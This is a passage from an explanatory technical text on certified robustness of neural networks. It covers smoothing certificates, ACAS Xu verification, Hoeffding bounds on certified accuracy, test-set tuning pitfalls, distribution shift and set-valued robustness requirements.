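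Gaussian smoothing certifies balls measured in straight-line distance, and *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions to other shapes. A straight-line certificate covers the balls used elsewhere in certified training only if its radius reaches their corners. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the corners are 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, from the center. In the example above, the certificate would reach that far with 100,000 unanimous copies but not with 1,000.

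### Verifying a whole input domain

For some networks, a verifier can check every input that the system is meant to handle. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that *Reluplex* used as a test case. Its networks take five numbers, such as the distance to another aircraft and that aircraft's speed, and score five possible manoeuvres. One requirement concerns the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. A proof of this requirement covers every combination of readings that fits that description. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) later used a variant of GloRo Nets to certify an ACAS Xu safety property efficiently. Similarly, the proof for the steering network verified with Vehicle covers all pairs of sensor readings in a stated range.

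This works because the networks are small and have few inputs, and because somebody has specified what the output should be. Dividing each of five inputs into ten intervals gives 100,000 boxes to check, while dividing each pixel of a 784-pixel image the same way gives 10^784. Image classifiers also have no comparable specification, because nobody can write a formula that covers all pictures of a cat.

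In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Fijalkow and Gupta (2019) proposed replacing the missing formula with a generative model, a network that turns random numbers into realistic images of a chosen class. A random starting point passes their test if the classifier gives the right class to every image the generator produces from numbers within ε of it. They call the classifier (ε, δ)-robust if, for each class, at least a share 1 − δ of random starting points pass.

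This extends the requirement beyond a fixed test set, but estimating the share still requires sampling starting points and verifying each one. Fijalkow and Gupta say a single check takes between dozens of seconds and a few minutes. At 30 seconds each, 10,000 checks would take about 83 hours, so the researchers searched for violations instead of running the full test. Even the full test would cover only images the generator can make.

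### Estimating certified accuracy on new inputs

Random sampling also gives a guarantee without a generator. It bounds how many inputs are unsafe, but does not show whether a particular new input is safe. Mangal and colleagues name Hoeffding's inequality as one way to derive this bound from the sample.

Fix a trained network, a verifier and a radius. Let A be the population certified accuracy, the share of all inputs in deployment for which the verifier would prove the correct class throughout the ball. Draw N of those inputs at random, label them, and run the verifier on each. Score 1 if it proves the correct class and 0 otherwise, including when it runs out of time. The average score Â is the measured certified accuracy. Since the scores are independent and lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives

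$$P(\hat{A} - A \ge t) \le e^{-2Nt^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for t gives

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2N}}$$

For N = 10,000, t is 0.0122, so with 95% confidence, the population certified accuracy is at most 1.22 percentage points below the measured value. If the verifier certifies 5,000 of the 10,000 inputs, the population figure is at least 48.78%. A more precise binomial calculation would reduce the margin to about 0.8 points here, but Hoeffding's bound is simple and holds for any accuracy.

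The confidence level describes the procedure. If many developers each drew a fresh test set and made this calculation, at most 5% of them would overstate their guarantee. Smaller samples need a larger allowance t, and halving t takes four times as many inputs. Some of the distillation experiments used 500 images, which gives an allowance of 5.5 percentage points.

The result also limits how far an attacker can lower accuracy. Mangal and colleagues prove that accuracy under any attack within the radius is at least the population certified accuracy, as long as the perturbations do not change the correct label. The developer in the example can therefore expect at least 48.78% accuracy on inputs attacked within that radius.

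The calculation requires test inputs that are independent and come from the same distribution as the inputs in deployment. Ten thousand frames from one video are not independent, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The developer also has to choose the network before looking at its results on the test set.

### Tuning on the test set

Certified training research often breaks that last condition. Kaulen and colleagues say that choosing training settings by their test-set results seems to be common practice. They call this clearly problematic, but did it in their main experiments to compare their results with earlier ones.

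To measure the effect, Kaulen and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 searches using a random fifth of the training images as a validation set, and used the test set only for the final evaluation. The resulting trade-off curves were worse for every method at ε = 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255. The researchers conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. However, some of the gap may arise because setting aside a fifth of the images can leave less data for training.

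A developer who tries many networks and keeps the best will tend to pick one that was lucky on that test set. If the developer fixes 300 networks in advance, the guarantee has to hold for all of them at once, so each may use only 1/300 of the 5% risk. The allowance for 10,000 inputs then becomes

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(300 \times 20)}{2 \times 10{,}000}} \approx 0.0209$$

or 2.09 points instead of 1.22. This correction is not enough for a search that uses earlier test scores to choose the next settings, as the optimiser of Kaulen and colleagues did. The simplest solution is to tune on validation data and then measure certified accuracy once, on inputs that played no part in training or tuning.

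### Changed data, other perturbations and wrong requirements

The Hoeffding guarantee can fail as soon as the data change. Suppose 10% of the inputs in deployment come from a new kind of camera, and the verifier certifies none of them. Even if the other 90% are exactly like the test set, the guaranteed accuracy in the earlier example falls from 48.78% to 43.9%. Nobody can calculate this loss from the original test set alone.

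Fijalkow and Gupta measured the ordinary accuracy of standard MNIST classifiers and found that it fell from about 99.8% on the test set to around 93% on digits from a generator trained on rotated, sheared and shifted images. A robustly trained network from Mądry and colleagues did no better on the generated digits, at 93.17%. Some of the errors may come from flaws in the generated digits, because in a separate check people could not reliably identify four out of 100. The experiment did not measure certified accuracy.

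Individual certificates remain valid when the data change, because each one describes how the network behaves on a region of inputs, wherever those inputs came from. But checks run during deployment may then fail more often, or more often prove that a wrong answer is stable.

Every certificate also covers only one kind of change. A proof about small changes to each pixel does not cover a rotated photograph or a sticker on a stop sign. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that this attacker model is too weak, because real attackers need not keep their changes small, and too strong, because they often cannot control every pixel. They defend robustness to such an attacker as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, partly because nobody has a formal definition of which images look alike to a person.

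Finally, a correct proof can establish the wrong requirement. A verified region of text may contain sentences that need a different answer, and images can raise the same problem. Leino and Fredrikson give the example of a picture with two subjects, where either label would be reasonable but ordinary local robustness requires the network to give the same one throughout the ball. They propose letting the network return a small set of classes instead, such as "highway" and "pasture" for a satellite photograph that shows both, and proving that small perturbations cannot change the set. In one version, the developer lists the classes that may appear together, and the verifier can prove that the network respects this list but not that the list is sensible.
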